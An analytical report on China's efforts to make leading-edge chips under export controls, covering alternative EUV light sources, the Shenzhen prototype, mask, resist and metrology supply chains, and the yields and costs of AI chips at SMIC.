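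*激光诱导放电等离子体极紫外光源的研究* (王, 玄 and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory-built laser-induced discharge source and a simulation suggesting that it could convert 0.23% of its energy into useful EUV light. At that efficiency, a 600 W source would need about 260 kW of discharge power, even if no light were lost afterwards. That power draw would be tolerable, since a whole EUV scanner already draws more than 1 MW. The heat is a bigger problem, because much of it would end up in and around the electrodes, which eroded quickly in older discharge sources. Using a laser for part of the plasma heating reportedly helps, but TrendForce cites a Chinese commentator who thinks the method still struggles to match ASML's on performance and reliability.

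Another option is to keep the tin plasma and replace the laser. ASML's carbon dioxide lasers, made by the German company TRUMPF, weigh more than 17 tonnes each. Solid-state lasers are more compact and waste less electricity. A Shanghai team fired one at solid tin and converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into useful EUV light (胡, 何 and colleagues, 2025, *1 μm 激光激发固体 Sn 靶等离子体 EUV 辐射特性实验研究*). If half of that light were lost on the way to the scanner, a 600 W source would need a laser of about 35 kW. This is close to the 40 kW that heise online gives for ASML's lasers, so the change would not require more laser power. But the team would have to build a solid-state laser that powerful and hit moving droplets with it, because a solid target wears away.

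Free-electron lasers need no tin. An accelerator brings electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets whose alternating poles make them swerve from side to side and emit light. The light pushes the electrons into thin slices that emit in step, which makes the beam far brighter. The drawback is size. TRUMPF, which has an interest in the matter, says that making EUV light without a laser would take an accelerator as big as a football pitch. The American start-up xLight intends to build one and expects a prototype to be running in 2028. One accelerator could feed several scanners, which would spread the cost, but a breakdown would stop all of them.

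Physicists at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on a related idea called steady-state microbunching, which keeps the electrons circulating in a storage ring. In an ordinary ring, each electron emits independently, so N electrons give N times the light of one. If a laser packs the electrons into slices much thinner than the wavelength of the light they emit, their waves add up and the power grows with N². A ring that kept the electrons bunched this way on every turn could produce a continuous beam, and the Tsinghua physicists are aiming for at least 1 kW.

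The main experimental evidence dates from 2021, when Tsinghua physicists and German colleagues used a 1,064 nm laser to bunch electrons in a Berlin storage ring. The electrons still emitted light in step after one lap. EUV light has a wavelength nearly 80 times shorter than the laser's, and a production source would have to keep the electrons bunched for as long as the beam circulated. In 2023, Chinese social media users mistook a research synchrotron under construction near Beijing for a chip factory based on this idea.

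### Shorter wavelengths and helium atoms

A Russian institute in Nizhny Novgorod has proposed a machine that would use 11.2 nm light from a xenon plasma. Xenon is a gas, so it would leave no metal on the collector. By the Rayleigh criterion, the shorter wavelength would improve resolution by about 17% if everything else stayed the same.

But changing the wavelength would require other changes too. ASML's mirrors consist of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, spaced to reflect 13.5 nm light. Thinner layers of the same materials would not work below about 12.4 nm, where silicon absorbs strongly. The Russian proposal relies on mirrors containing beryllium, which is toxic, and would also need its own masks and resists. These requirements matter less to Russia than they would to TSMC, because Russia can't buy the standard parts anyway.

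Substrate, a San Francisco start-up that launched publicly in October 2025, uses an accelerator to make X-rays. It claims to have printed features about 12 nm wide, but at launch it did not disclose the wavelength or most of the design. Mirrors that face an X-ray beam reflect very little of it, so the optics can't simply copy ASML's. Photon noise would also be worse than with EUV, because a photon at 1 nm has 13.5 times the energy of an EUV photon.

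Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company, wants to replace light with helium atoms. Atoms also behave as waves, and at the speeds involved their wavelength is below 0.1 nm, so diffraction would hardly limit the pattern. Because helium atoms are neutral, they don't repel one another as electrons do, but they are also difficult to steer, so Lace shapes the beam with a mask full of tiny holes. The work is at an early stage, and the history of electron-beam writing shows that a fine beam doesn't guarantee high throughput.

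### China's prototype machine

China's most advanced known project uses the same wavelength as ASML's machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes the prototype, which former ASML engineers helped to build. According to two people with knowledge of the project, the team reverse-engineered ASML's machines and finished the prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor because the team failed to match ASML's compact design and made the machine much larger to get more power.

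The prototype produces EUV light, but according to Tom's Hardware it had still not made any chips as of August 2026. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The prototype's main weakness is its optics. ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and the Shenzhen team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. A state institute in Changchun brought the light into the prototype's optical system, though one of Reuters' sources said the optics still needed a lot of work. The team also relies on parts salvaged from older ASML machines and on restricted components from Nikon and Canon. A first chip from this prototype would therefore be weak evidence that China could build ten more machines like it.

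The project has experienced people. China has recruited Lin Nan, who once led ASML's light source technology and whose Shanghai group did the solid-state laser experiment. Jeff Koch, the SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer who also assessed Canon's imprint tool, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was "just a question of timeline". He said it would be meaningful progress if the light source had enough power, ran reliably and didn't cause too much contamination.

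In September 2026 the website BGR published *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing* (Griessel, 2026), with a summary that wrongly calls Shanghai Aishengna the only company able to make EUV machines. That company is ASML. The article is about Aishengna's immersion DUV scanners, and the error probably comes from an ambiguous "the company" in a passage about both firms. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) also describes Aishengna's programme as immersion DUV.

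### Langdao's 15 W source

In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex, a company spun out of a Tsinghua plasma laboratory two years earlier, showed a tin-droplet EUV source at a Shanghai trade fair. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* lists the company's specifications for its low-power model: a 1,000 W drive laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running. Staff at the fair said that 90% of the system was Chinese and that mass production of the source was three to five years away, which would mean between 2029 and 2031. No public report connects Langdao's source with the Shenzhen prototype.

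Using 600 W and 220 wafers an hour for ASML, and assuming equally good optics and the same dose, the throughput with Langdao's source would be

220 × 15 / 600 = 5.5 wafers an hour

Using Hummler's figure of 500 W gives 6.6 wafers an hour. ASML's first pre-production EUV machine, from 2010, provides a rough check. According to WikiChip, it had a 10 W source and could process up to 10 wafers an hour at a dose of 10 millijoules per cm². Scaling that to 15 W and 30 millijoules per cm² gives up to 5 wafers an hour.

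Even 5.5 may be too high. ASML quotes the power left after the collector, but Langdao doesn't say where it measured its 15 W. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that the source converts just over 2% of the laser's power. With a 1,000 W laser, that makes about 20 W at the plasma. For 15 W to reach the scanner, the collector would have to deliver three quarters of that. But EUV mirrors reflect only about 70%, and a collector can't catch all the light. Unless the efficiency is well above 2%, Langdao probably measured before the collector.

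The table applies the same scaling to the earlier example line of 40,000 wafers a year and ten critical layers. Each machine again runs 7,000 hours a year.

| Power after the collector | Wafers per hour | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 W (Langdao, if the collector loses half) | 2.8 | 21 |
| 15 W (Langdao, if measured after the collector) | 5.5 | 11 |
| 100 W | 37 | 2 |
| 600 W (ASML) | 220 | 1 |

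ASML's source is 40 times as powerful as Langdao's, and no commercial chipmaker would accept the 5.5 wafers an hour that a scanner with Langdao's source would process. But for a state that cared only about supply, eleven such scanners could be enough to make a million full-field processors a year at a yield of 42%. Matching that output with electron-beam machines would take about 560 of them, with a current of 1 µA. Raising the power of the light source from 15 to 100 W would help such a state much more than raising it from 100 to 600 W.

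This assumes that the sources run almost all year, but 100 hours is only about four days. It also assumes that each source sits in a complete, accurate scanner. *Gigaphoton hits 20W with EUV source* (2013) reported that Gigaphoton of Japan had reached a peak of 20 W early that year. More than a decade later, its sources are used in inspection and measuring equipment, not production scanners, according to TMTPost's *厚度决定速度*. Langdao's 15 W model may be used the same way, though the company says it is also developing a high-power source.

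TMTPost, a Chinese business site, describes Langdao's machine as the first in China to make the laser, droplets, collector, vacuum and controls work together. But if Reuters' sources are right, the Shenzhen team had already made EUV light more than a year earlier. Langdao's contribution was to do this publicly and with mostly Chinese parts.

South Korean specialists were unimpressed. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests that such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are futile. He points out that Esol, a Korean firm, could also announce that it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for chip production. Jo reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Their doubt does not rule out a first working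 chip in 2030, because a machine can make one good chip years before it is ready for a production line.

### The rest of the machine

Chinese brokers cited by TMTPost estimate that the light source makes up only 15 to 20% of an EUV scanner's value. They put the optics at 24 to 33% and the stages that carry the wafers at 12 to 15%.

Poor mirrors would quickly cancel out gains from a better source. If each mirror and the mask reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, the wafer would receive less than half as much after eleven reflections. The example line would then need about 24 machines with 15 W sources instead of 11, unless more powerful sources made up for the lost light. The mirrors must also be almost perfectly smooth and accurately shaped, because errors in their shape blur and shift the pattern, which extra power can't correct.

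The machine must also hold a vacuum, keep tin off the optics, and move the mask and wafer in step while sensors correct their positions. A weak source makes some of this easier, because the stages can move slowly and the mirrors heat up less. By contrast, ASML's scanner at 1,000 W has to withstand more power and move the mask faster. But at 5.5 wafers an hour, each wafer spends about eleven minutes in the machine, so the machine has to keep its alignment to within a nanometre or two for much longer than ASML's does.

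If Chinese engineers keep the wavelength at 13.5 nm, they can at least copy a working design and the kinds of mask and resist that suit it. A team that chose 11.2 nm or X-rays would have to develop its own.

### Who would control a new source

Van Gerven names xLight, Substrate and Tau Systems as companies with alternatives to ASML's light source. All three are American, and their success would not by itself help China.

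xLight wants to replace the tin plasma but would still send its light into scanners that someone else has to build, which for now means ASML. Substrate is more of a threat to ASML, because it is developing a whole exposure tool. It plans to run its own chip factories instead of selling the tool, so there might be no machines on the market for China to buy. If Substrate succeeded, Washington would depend less on the Dutch government to keep leading-edge lithography out of China. Lace could also weaken ASML's monopoly, but its technology would start out under Norwegian control.

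The Shenzhen project, Langdao and Tsinghua's storage ring differ from the other efforts because a machine made entirely in China would not need a Dutch or American export licence. The two governments can still restrict foreign parts, which the Shenzhen prototype depends on. The prototype's mirrors deserve more attention than further increases in the power of Langdao's source. Even a 600 W source cannot expose wafers without a scanner, and 15 W could already be enough to expose useful numbers of them in a scanner with good optics.

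## What else does leading-edge patterning need besides the exposure tool?

Even a scanner with excellent optics is only one of the many machines and materials used to make a chip layer. For a critical wiring layer, such as the finest one in SMIC's N+3 process, a chipmaker first corrects the pattern with software and writes it onto masks. The factory then prints the pattern in resist, measures the result and etches the layer. Chinese companies are strong in some of these steps and barely present in others.

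### From the design to the mask

Light rounds off corners and shortens lines, so a mask that copied the design exactly would print the wrong shapes. Correction software predicts these errors and distorts the mask pattern to cancel them. According to Longtu Photomask's May 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, fixed rules are enough for masks for chips of 130 nm or coarser. Masks for 28 to 40 nm chips need a model of the printing process, plus corrections for errors in making the mask itself. Multipatterning also requires software to divide each layer among several masks.

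ASML and two US-based companies, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, sell the leading correction software. SMIC's chips show that the software SMIC uses is good enough for 7 nm-class layers, but not who supplied it. Longtu has written its own correction program, but for 180 nm chips.

A mask starts as a blank, a quartz plate coated with a film that blocks light. The mask shop writes the pattern in resist, etches it into the film, inspects and repairs the plate, then adds a pellicle, a transparent cover that keeps dust off the pattern. Longtu, a Shenzhen company that plans a production line for 28 to 40 nm masks, lists its main suppliers and the Chinese companies that might replace them.

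| What the mask shop needs | Longtu's main suppliers | Possible Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Electron-beam mask writers | NuFlare, JEOL (Japan) | 48th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group |
| Developing and etching tools | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), Applied Materials (US) | Changzhou Ruize, Jiangsu Leuven Instruments |
| Defect inspection | KLA (US) | Shanghai Yuwei, Changzhou Weipu |
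| Blanks | Hoya, Shin-Etsu (Japan) | Shanghai Chuanxin, Changsha Shaoguang |
| Pellicles | Shin-Etsu, Mitsui (Japan) | None named |

Ruize, Yuwei and Weipu have supplied some tools to Longtu's newest plant, and the two Chinese blank makers sell Longtu lower-grade plates. But the plant mass-produces masks only for 90 nm and coarser chips and is still sending 65 nm samples to customers, so its use of Chinese tools is weak evidence that they could work for finer masks.

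Mask writers are a bigger gap. According to TrendForce, Zhejiang University's electron-beam machine, Xizhi, draws lines 8 nm wide with a precision of 0.6 nm and is intended for research institutes that could not buy foreign tools. Mask shops also need speed, and Trojer and colleagues argue that single-beam writers have reached fundamental limits in productivity and accuracy at the leading edge, and that multi-beam machines must replace them there. IMS and NuFlare sell multi-beam machines, but no Chinese company is publicly known to.

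How hard the masks are to make depends on the patterning route. An immersion scanner has a resolution limit of 38 nm and shrinks the mask pattern fourfold, so the main lines on each mask for a multipatterned layer are at least 150 nm wide, about the same as on a mask for a 28 nm chip. Placing those lines is harder than on a 28 nm mask, because the patterns on up to four masks have to line up. A nanoimprint template for the same layer would need lines about 16 nm wide.

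Inspecting photomasks costs more than writing them. Longtu's budget for its new line includes 528 million yuan for six defect inspection machines and 340 million yuan for four mask writers. Inspection, measurement and repair together make up 56% of the equipment budget.

China makes about 10% of the semiconductor masks it uses and only 3% of the high-end ones, according to industry association figures in a March 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange from Guanshi Technology, a display-parts maker that has moved into masks. SMIC makes its most advanced masks in-house, and the 3% figure may not count them, so it is a poor guide to SMIC's position. Longtu says that only a very few leading Chinese chipmakers can make masks for chips finer than 28 nm.

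### Resist and the machine that applies it

Resist for immersion scanners contains a resin and a compound that releases acid when light hits it. When the factory bakes the wafer after exposure, each acid molecule alters many parts of the resin, so a small dose of light is enough. The acid also spreads during the bake, so an uneven temperature makes some lines wider than others. The ingredients have to be extremely pure, because even traces of metal can cause defects.

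Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, hold 72.5% of the market for 193 nm resists, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the immersion type. A looser estimate, in Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant*, is that Chinese companies supply less than 5% of all 193 nm and EUV resists.

Xuzhou B&C, which Huawei has invested in, may be the most promising Chinese photoresist supplier. It makes its own resins and acid-releasing compounds and has supplied JSR since 2012, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). Its chairman says that some of its 193 nm products have passed tests at leading chipmakers, but that mass production of several core advanced resists is up to five years away.

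Chipmakers are reluctant to change resist because a slightly different batch can shift line widths across a whole process. This is a bigger obstacle than production volume. If each coating takes about 2 millilitres, the earlier example line, with 40,000 wafers a year and ten critical layers, would use about 3,200 litres a year even at four exposures per layer. Nata Opto-electronic, another Chinese supplier, can make 50 tonnes a year. Its resist passed a customer's tests in December 2020, yet by 2024 the company had sold little. Chipmakers also can't rely on a large stockpile, since resist usually expires within about a year.

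A Chinese EUV machine would also need resists and mask blanks made for EUV. TrendForce reports that only JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu mass-produce EUV resist, while Chinese versions are still in development. Japanese companies control more than 90% of the market for the resists and mask blanks used at the leading edge, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*.

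The machine that spreads, bakes and develops the resist is called a track, and it is physically linked to the scanner. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89% of the world market in 2022, and its chief executive put its share at 100% for EUV production. Tom's Hardware reports that Kingsemi of Shenyang has reached the 28 nm class and is aiming for 14 nm. *China Semicap*, Bernstein's annual study of the Chinese market (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), estimates that Chinese suppliers met only a low single-digit percentage of domestic demand for tracks in 2025. The share was similar for scanners, although tracks get much less attention.

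### Measuring the layer

After developing the resist, the factory measures overlay and line width and looks for defects. It can still strip the resist and redo the layer at this point, but not after etching the film below. A common rule of thumb is that a measuring tool's error should be at most a tenth of the error allowed in what it measures. Keeping overlay error within 2.5 nm therefore requires measurements accurate to about 0.25 nm.

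KLA also leads the market for measurement and inspection tools, alongside Hitachi High-Tech of Japan and ASML. Lin and colleagues estimate that Chinese suppliers met 10% of domestic demand for these tools in 2025, after their sales grew by 63% in a year. This growth probably came mostly from less advanced tools, since Yole Group, a market research firm, finds that China still depends on foreign vendors for high-end ones.

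### Etching and deposition

China's toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition. In 2024 they had 11% of world sales of dry (gas-based) etching tools and 7% for deposition tools, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2019 each share was about 2%. The main foreign suppliers are Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron.

The Chinese companies do better in their home market. Lin and colleagues estimate that Chinese toolmakers met 31% of domestic demand for dry etching tools and 27% for deposition tools in 2025. AMEC, one of the two largest Chinese makers of etching tools, had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). That count doesn't show how many of the chambers etch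 critical layers.

Estimates of the domestic share of all chipmaking equipment vary more. Lin and colleagues put it at 21% in 2025, and Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* at 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) cites a figure of 35% from China's semiconductor industry association. The association probably counts differently, but all three sources agree that the share is rising quickly.

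SMIC makes its finest lines with SAQP, which spaces the lines using a coating that must be equally thick everywhere. Chipmakers usually deposit this coating with atomic layer deposition tools, which build up the film one layer of atoms at a time. CSET found that Chinese companies made less than 1% of world sales of these tools in 2024, but it warns that market share lags behind technical progress. Both AMEC and its rival Piotech now offer such tools.

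Chinese factories also still buy American etching tools. Lam's sales in China rose 36% in 2025, when export bans still didn't cover most dry etching tools. Lin and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to new demand from advanced logic, where Lam is strong. China is 31% self-sufficient in etching overall, so the share is probably lower for advanced logic chips.

### What each route removes, keeps or worsens

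The table compares each route with printing the same layer in one exposure on a conventional scanner.

| Dependency | DUV multipatterning | Nanoimprint | Electron-beam direct write | Self-assembly on a DUV guide | Chinese EUV machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens or mirrors | Keeps | Removes | Removes, but needs beam sources and columns | Keeps | Worsens: near-perfect mirrors |
| Resist | Keeps | Keeps, as a special liquid | Worsens: must be sensitive without adding random errors | Worsens: adds very pure polymers | Worsens: only Japanese mass producers |
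| Tracks | Worsens: more rounds | Mostly removes: the tool applies its own resist | Keeps | Worsens: extra coating and baking | Keeps |
| Blanks and mask writers | Worsens: several masks per layer | Worsens: features at full size | Removes | Worsens: still needs cut masks | Worsens: reflective blanks |
| Mask inspection | Worsens: more masks | Worsens greatly: finer features, many copies | Removes | Worsens: more masks | Worsens: finer features |
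| Overlay and defect measurement | Worsens greatly | Worsens: particles, repeating flaws | Worsens: no mask to check beforehand | Worsens: dislocated lines | Keeps |
| Etching and deposition | Worsens greatly | Keeps | Keeps | Worsens slightly | Keeps |
| Correction software | Worsens: splits layers | Keeps, for different distortions | Worsens: electron scattering, fast data | Worsens: has to model the polymer | Worsens: has to model mirror effects |

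DUV multipatterning suits China's toolmakers best because much of the extra work it requires is etching and deposition. It also makes overlay measurement more important, and China still relies on foreign tools for that.

Nanoimprint, by contrast, removes the lens, which China has great difficulty making, but increases the need for fine mask writers and inspection machines, for which Chinese substitutes are also weak. If each template lasted 50 wafers, the 20,000-wafer-a-month factory described earlier would need 11 inspection machines. They would cost almost a billion yuan at the average price in Longtu's budget, and that price is for machines that handle much coarser patterns.

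Direct write avoids the entire mask supply chain, which makes it attractive to a country under export controls. But it can introduce a new error on any wafer, whereas a mask can be checked once before it prints thousands of them. If electron beams made only the cuts in SAQP lines, the process would still need a lot of etching and deposition.

### Why buying the tools is not enough

A factory could own every item in the table and still make few working chips. Each step has settings for time, temperature, gas flow and dose, and changing one often affects the steps before and after it. Engineers find good combinations largely by running wafers and counting defects.

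Suppose a process has 0.3 fatal defects per cm², and an engineer thinks a new etching setting would lower that to 0.29. A wafer of full-field processors has about 515 cm² of chips, and so about 155 fatal defects on average. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 12, while the new setting would lower it by only about five. To distinguish the improvement from chance by two standard errors, the engineer needs nearly 50 wafers with each setting.

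Real wafers vary more than this, and a wafer can take two or three months to get through an advanced factory. Engineers can learn faster by testing a few layers at a time, but a slow exposure tool limits how much that helps. An electron-beam machine that took ten hours per wafer would need almost six weeks to write one layer on all the wafers for this single test. A slow tool therefore reduces output and also slows the learning that would raise yield.

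Experienced engineers know which settings to try first and what usually causes a particular flaw, but the exact settings they used before won't work on different machines with different materials. Settings may not even carry over within one plant. Longtu found that settings for positive resist, which washes away where the beam hits it, were hard to reuse for negative resist, which stays where the beam hits it.

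Guanshi's mask project shows how much a newcomer can achieve with money and experienced staff. The company set up a subsidiary in Ningbo in April 2023 and bought 31 imported machines for 1.2 billion yuan. It hired a manager with more than 35 years in mask making, including at TSMC and SMIC, and a process chief with a similar background and more than 25 years' experience. Each had previously helped set up four mask shops.

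By March 2025 Guanshi had a complete production line for 40 nm masks and had delivered 55 nm masks for testing. Eleven months later, it was mass-producing some masks for 65 nm and coarser chips, but its 40 nm masks had not reached pilot production. About 96% of its mask revenue had come from masks coarser than 65 nm. The company told the exchange that its know-how comes from systematically studying machine settings for different products over a long time, not from simply using the equipment.

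The 40 nm delay is the most informative, because Guanshi makes 40 and 55 nm masks on the same machines. Its 28 nm writer arrived only in December 2025, so slow progress at 28 nm means little. Customers' tests usually take six to nine months, which explains part of the wait. Guanshi was trying to raise more money, so it had little reason to understate its progress.

SMIC has clearly learned to run a demanding process on foreign tools, so Guanshi's experience does not show that China can't acquire this knowledge. SMIC's licensing of N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong will better test how well such knowledge transfers within China, because Hua Hong will get the instructions but have to tune them to its own machines.

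Chinese toolmakers also have to learn from production wafers, and government policy now helps them get access. Van Gerven cites reports that Beijing approves a chipmaker's expansion only if at least half of the new equipment comes from domestic suppliers. CSET expects export controls to push factories further towards developing tools jointly with Chinese suppliers. Chipmakers may lose some yield at first, but makers of tracks and measurement tools would get production experience that they could hardly get any other way.

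## Can a state that disregards cost make an uneconomic method work for AI chips?

A commercial chipmaker that can buy EUV machines has little reason to write wafers with electron beams or run a scanner on a 15 W light source, because each chip would cost more. A state under export controls may accept the higher cost. If it considers AI chips vital, it can scrap most of what its factories make, run ten slow tools where a competitor runs one, and cover the losses with public money. A method's commercial failure would then be weak evidence that the state couldn't use it to get around the controls.

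In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say that ASML's older NXT:1980 immersion scanners could probably go beyond 7 nm if throughput and yield can be "ignored or subsidized". Experts cited by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* doubt that going further without EUV would be economically viable. They could both be right about the cost, since a state can subsidize an unprofitable process. But low yield and throughput also mean that a factory makes fewer chips, and subsidizing its losses doesn't make up the shortfall.

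### What low yield does to cost and output

Suppose a finished wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 80 chips of 6.6 cm² each. That is about the size of each of the two chips that Huawei joins in one package to make its Ascend 910C, an AI processor. The yield formula from earlier gives the following results.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Working chips per wafer | Cost per working chip | Wafers a month for a million two-chip processors a year |
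|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41 | $490 | 4,100 |
| 0.3 | 11 | $1,800 | 15,200 |
| 0.5 | 3 | $6,700 | 55,600 |

Even at 0.5 defects per cm², the two chips for one processor cost about $13,300. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's roadmap that Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT sells for about $20,000 and the B300 from Nvidia, the American market leader, for $40,000. Memory and packaging would add to Huawei's costs, so it might lose money on each processor. But a state could buy these chips for a million processors a year for about $13.3 billion.

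Output is the harder problem. A factory makes about a fourteenth as many working chips at 0.5 defects per cm² as at 0.1, so the state would need about 14 times as many scanners, etching tools and trained crews to make up the difference. Reducing defects from 0.5 to 0.3 per cm² would nearly quadruple output without any new tools, so yield would matter a great deal even to a state that ignored cost.

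Spare computing blocks would improve these figures. If identical blocks cover 60% of the chip and it can work without one of them, the number of working chips per wafer rises from 41, 11 and 3 to about 58, 24 and 9. The best case then produces between six and seven times as many working chips as the worst, instead of 14 times as many. The factory can also sell chips with more faults as slower models. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* mentions this option for Cambricon, a Chinese designer whose yield at SMIC is reportedly about 20%.

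Smaller chips also help. The Ascend 950 uses two chips of about 4 cm² each, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. At 0.5 defects per cm², 13.5% of chips that size would work, compared with 3.7% of the larger ones, so each wafer would provide more than three times as much working silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* outlines a strategy in which smaller chips, advanced packaging and a doubling of SMIC's capacity could give China reasonable yields and large volumes.

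### Where SMIC's yields and capacity stand

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced processes, but outside estimates are fairly close once converted to defects per cm². SemiAnalysis gives the most favourable estimate, 0.14 defects per cm². Morgan Stanley forecast a 30% yield for AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the yield of fully working chips at 20%, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Epoch AI uses an example in which 70% of Huawei's 1.37 cm² phone chips work.

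| Estimate | Implied fatal defects per cm² | Working 6.6 cm² chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 0.14 | 32 |
| Morgan Stanley | 0.18 | 24 |
| CSIS | 0.24 | 16 |
| Epoch AI's example | 0.26 | 14 |

The conversion assumes that every failure comes from a random defect. Some chips fail because they run too slowly or need too much voltage, so the true defect densities may be lower. The estimates also date from different times, and SMIC has probably improved since the earlier ones. Still, they all fall between the first two rows of the cost example, at roughly $600 to $1,400 per working chip. DUV multipatterning at 7 nm is expensive, but far from so expensive that only a state could afford it.

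Estimates of capacity differ much more. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called these figures conservative. CSIS's industry sources gave a target of 50,000 by the end of 2025. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that put China's total output below 20,000, presumably also per month. The gap may be partly because some sources count installed capacity and others count wafers produced.

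Hua Hong, SMIC's main domestic rival, won't add much to the total yet. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts its expected output at several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Huawei seems to need only a modest share of these wafers for its AI processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026 (about 1.07 million of the 950 and 430,000 of the 910C). At 0.2 defects per cm², and with a fifth of the processors lost in packaging, the 2026 total would take about 8,000 wafers a month. That is less than half of even the Nikkei figure, and Huawei would need fewer if it still has chips it obtained from TSMC before the controls stopped it.

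This supports the view of Patel and colleagues that high-bandwidth memory, rather than the printing of processors, is now what holds Huawei back. By contrast, Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. These accounts could both be true, since Huawei may have enough wafers while smaller designers, who compete with it and with phone chips for SMIC's output, do not. TrendForce adds that SMIC's older N+2 process is still the most stable and highest-yielding advanced process in China, so the newer N+3 lines may not relieve the shortage quickly.

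### What the state can pay for

The Chinese state could afford the worst case above, $13.3 billion a year, for several years. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The worst case would exceed SMIC's entire capital budget, which TrendForce puts at $8.1 billion for 2025, with about the same planned for 2026. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and that its toolmaking affiliate SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion.

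So far, SMIC as a whole hasn't needed a bailout. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its profit more than doubled, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) notes that US sanctions have given the company a captive AI market, where it can raise prices. Customers who can't buy Nvidia's best processors thus bear some of the cost that the state would otherwise cover. These results don't show that SMIC's advanced lines make money, though. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes Chinese chipmakers' earnings to older kinds of chips.

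A state can also reassign wafers, which is much faster than building a factory. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC gave Ascends a fairly small share of its capacity because small phone chips yield better and are better business. Beijing could order SMIC to make AI chips instead. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi can still have their processors made by TSMC, so the country would not run out of phones.

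### What money can't buy quickly

A state can make up for a tool's slowness by using more copies only if someone can make them. The earlier direct-write example needed about 560 electron-beam machines. At an assumed $50 million each, they would cost $28 billion, less than the chip fund's third phase. But China would first have to develop the machine and then build an industry to produce it. Such an industry starts slowly, as China's domestic immersion scanners show, with about five planned for 2026.

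Learning also takes time, since each test wafer can spend months in the factory. A rich state can run many experiments side by side, but experiments that depend on earlier results must wait for them. It can hire experienced people, as Guanshi did for its mask plant, but only a limited number of people have run such processes. Money also won't change how many electrons a 16 nm square needs for a reliable exposure, or stop a hard particle from damaging a nanoimprint template.

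A state that ignores money still has to allocate scarce wafers, tools and engineers. In the example, DUV multipatterning with 0.2 defects per cm² gives about 21 working chips per wafer, while a new method with 0.5 would give three. Suppose the new method packed twice as many transistors into each chip, which is about the advantage TSMC's 3 nm-class process has over SMIC's N+3. It would then need to yield at least 11 working chips per wafer, which requires no more than about 0.3 defects per cm², to get more computing power from a wafer than DUV does. Below that yield, switching to the new method would reduce the country's computing power, however large the subsidy.

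This comparison assumes that both methods share the same etching, deposition and measuring tools. If the new method had its own production line, its few chips would add to total output, and the state might accept the low number while its engineers learned.

Public money therefore helps DUV multipatterning most, since the extra costs are mainly masks, processing steps and scrap. A state could also plausibly build a dozen or so EUV scanners with weak sources, if it had good enough optics, or a similar number of electron-beam machines to make the cuts on one layer. It could not soon build the hundreds of electron-beam machines needed to write whole layers, and buying thousands of nanoimprint templates would not reduce the defects on large chips.

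### Making up for weak chips with more of them

A state can connect more chips instead of improving them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system, while Nvidia's comparable rack has 72 processors. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reports that the Huawei system draws 559 kW, compared with 145 kW for Nvidia's, and uses about 2.3 times as much power per unit of computing. It therefore delivers roughly 1.7 times as much computing power for nearly four times the electricity.

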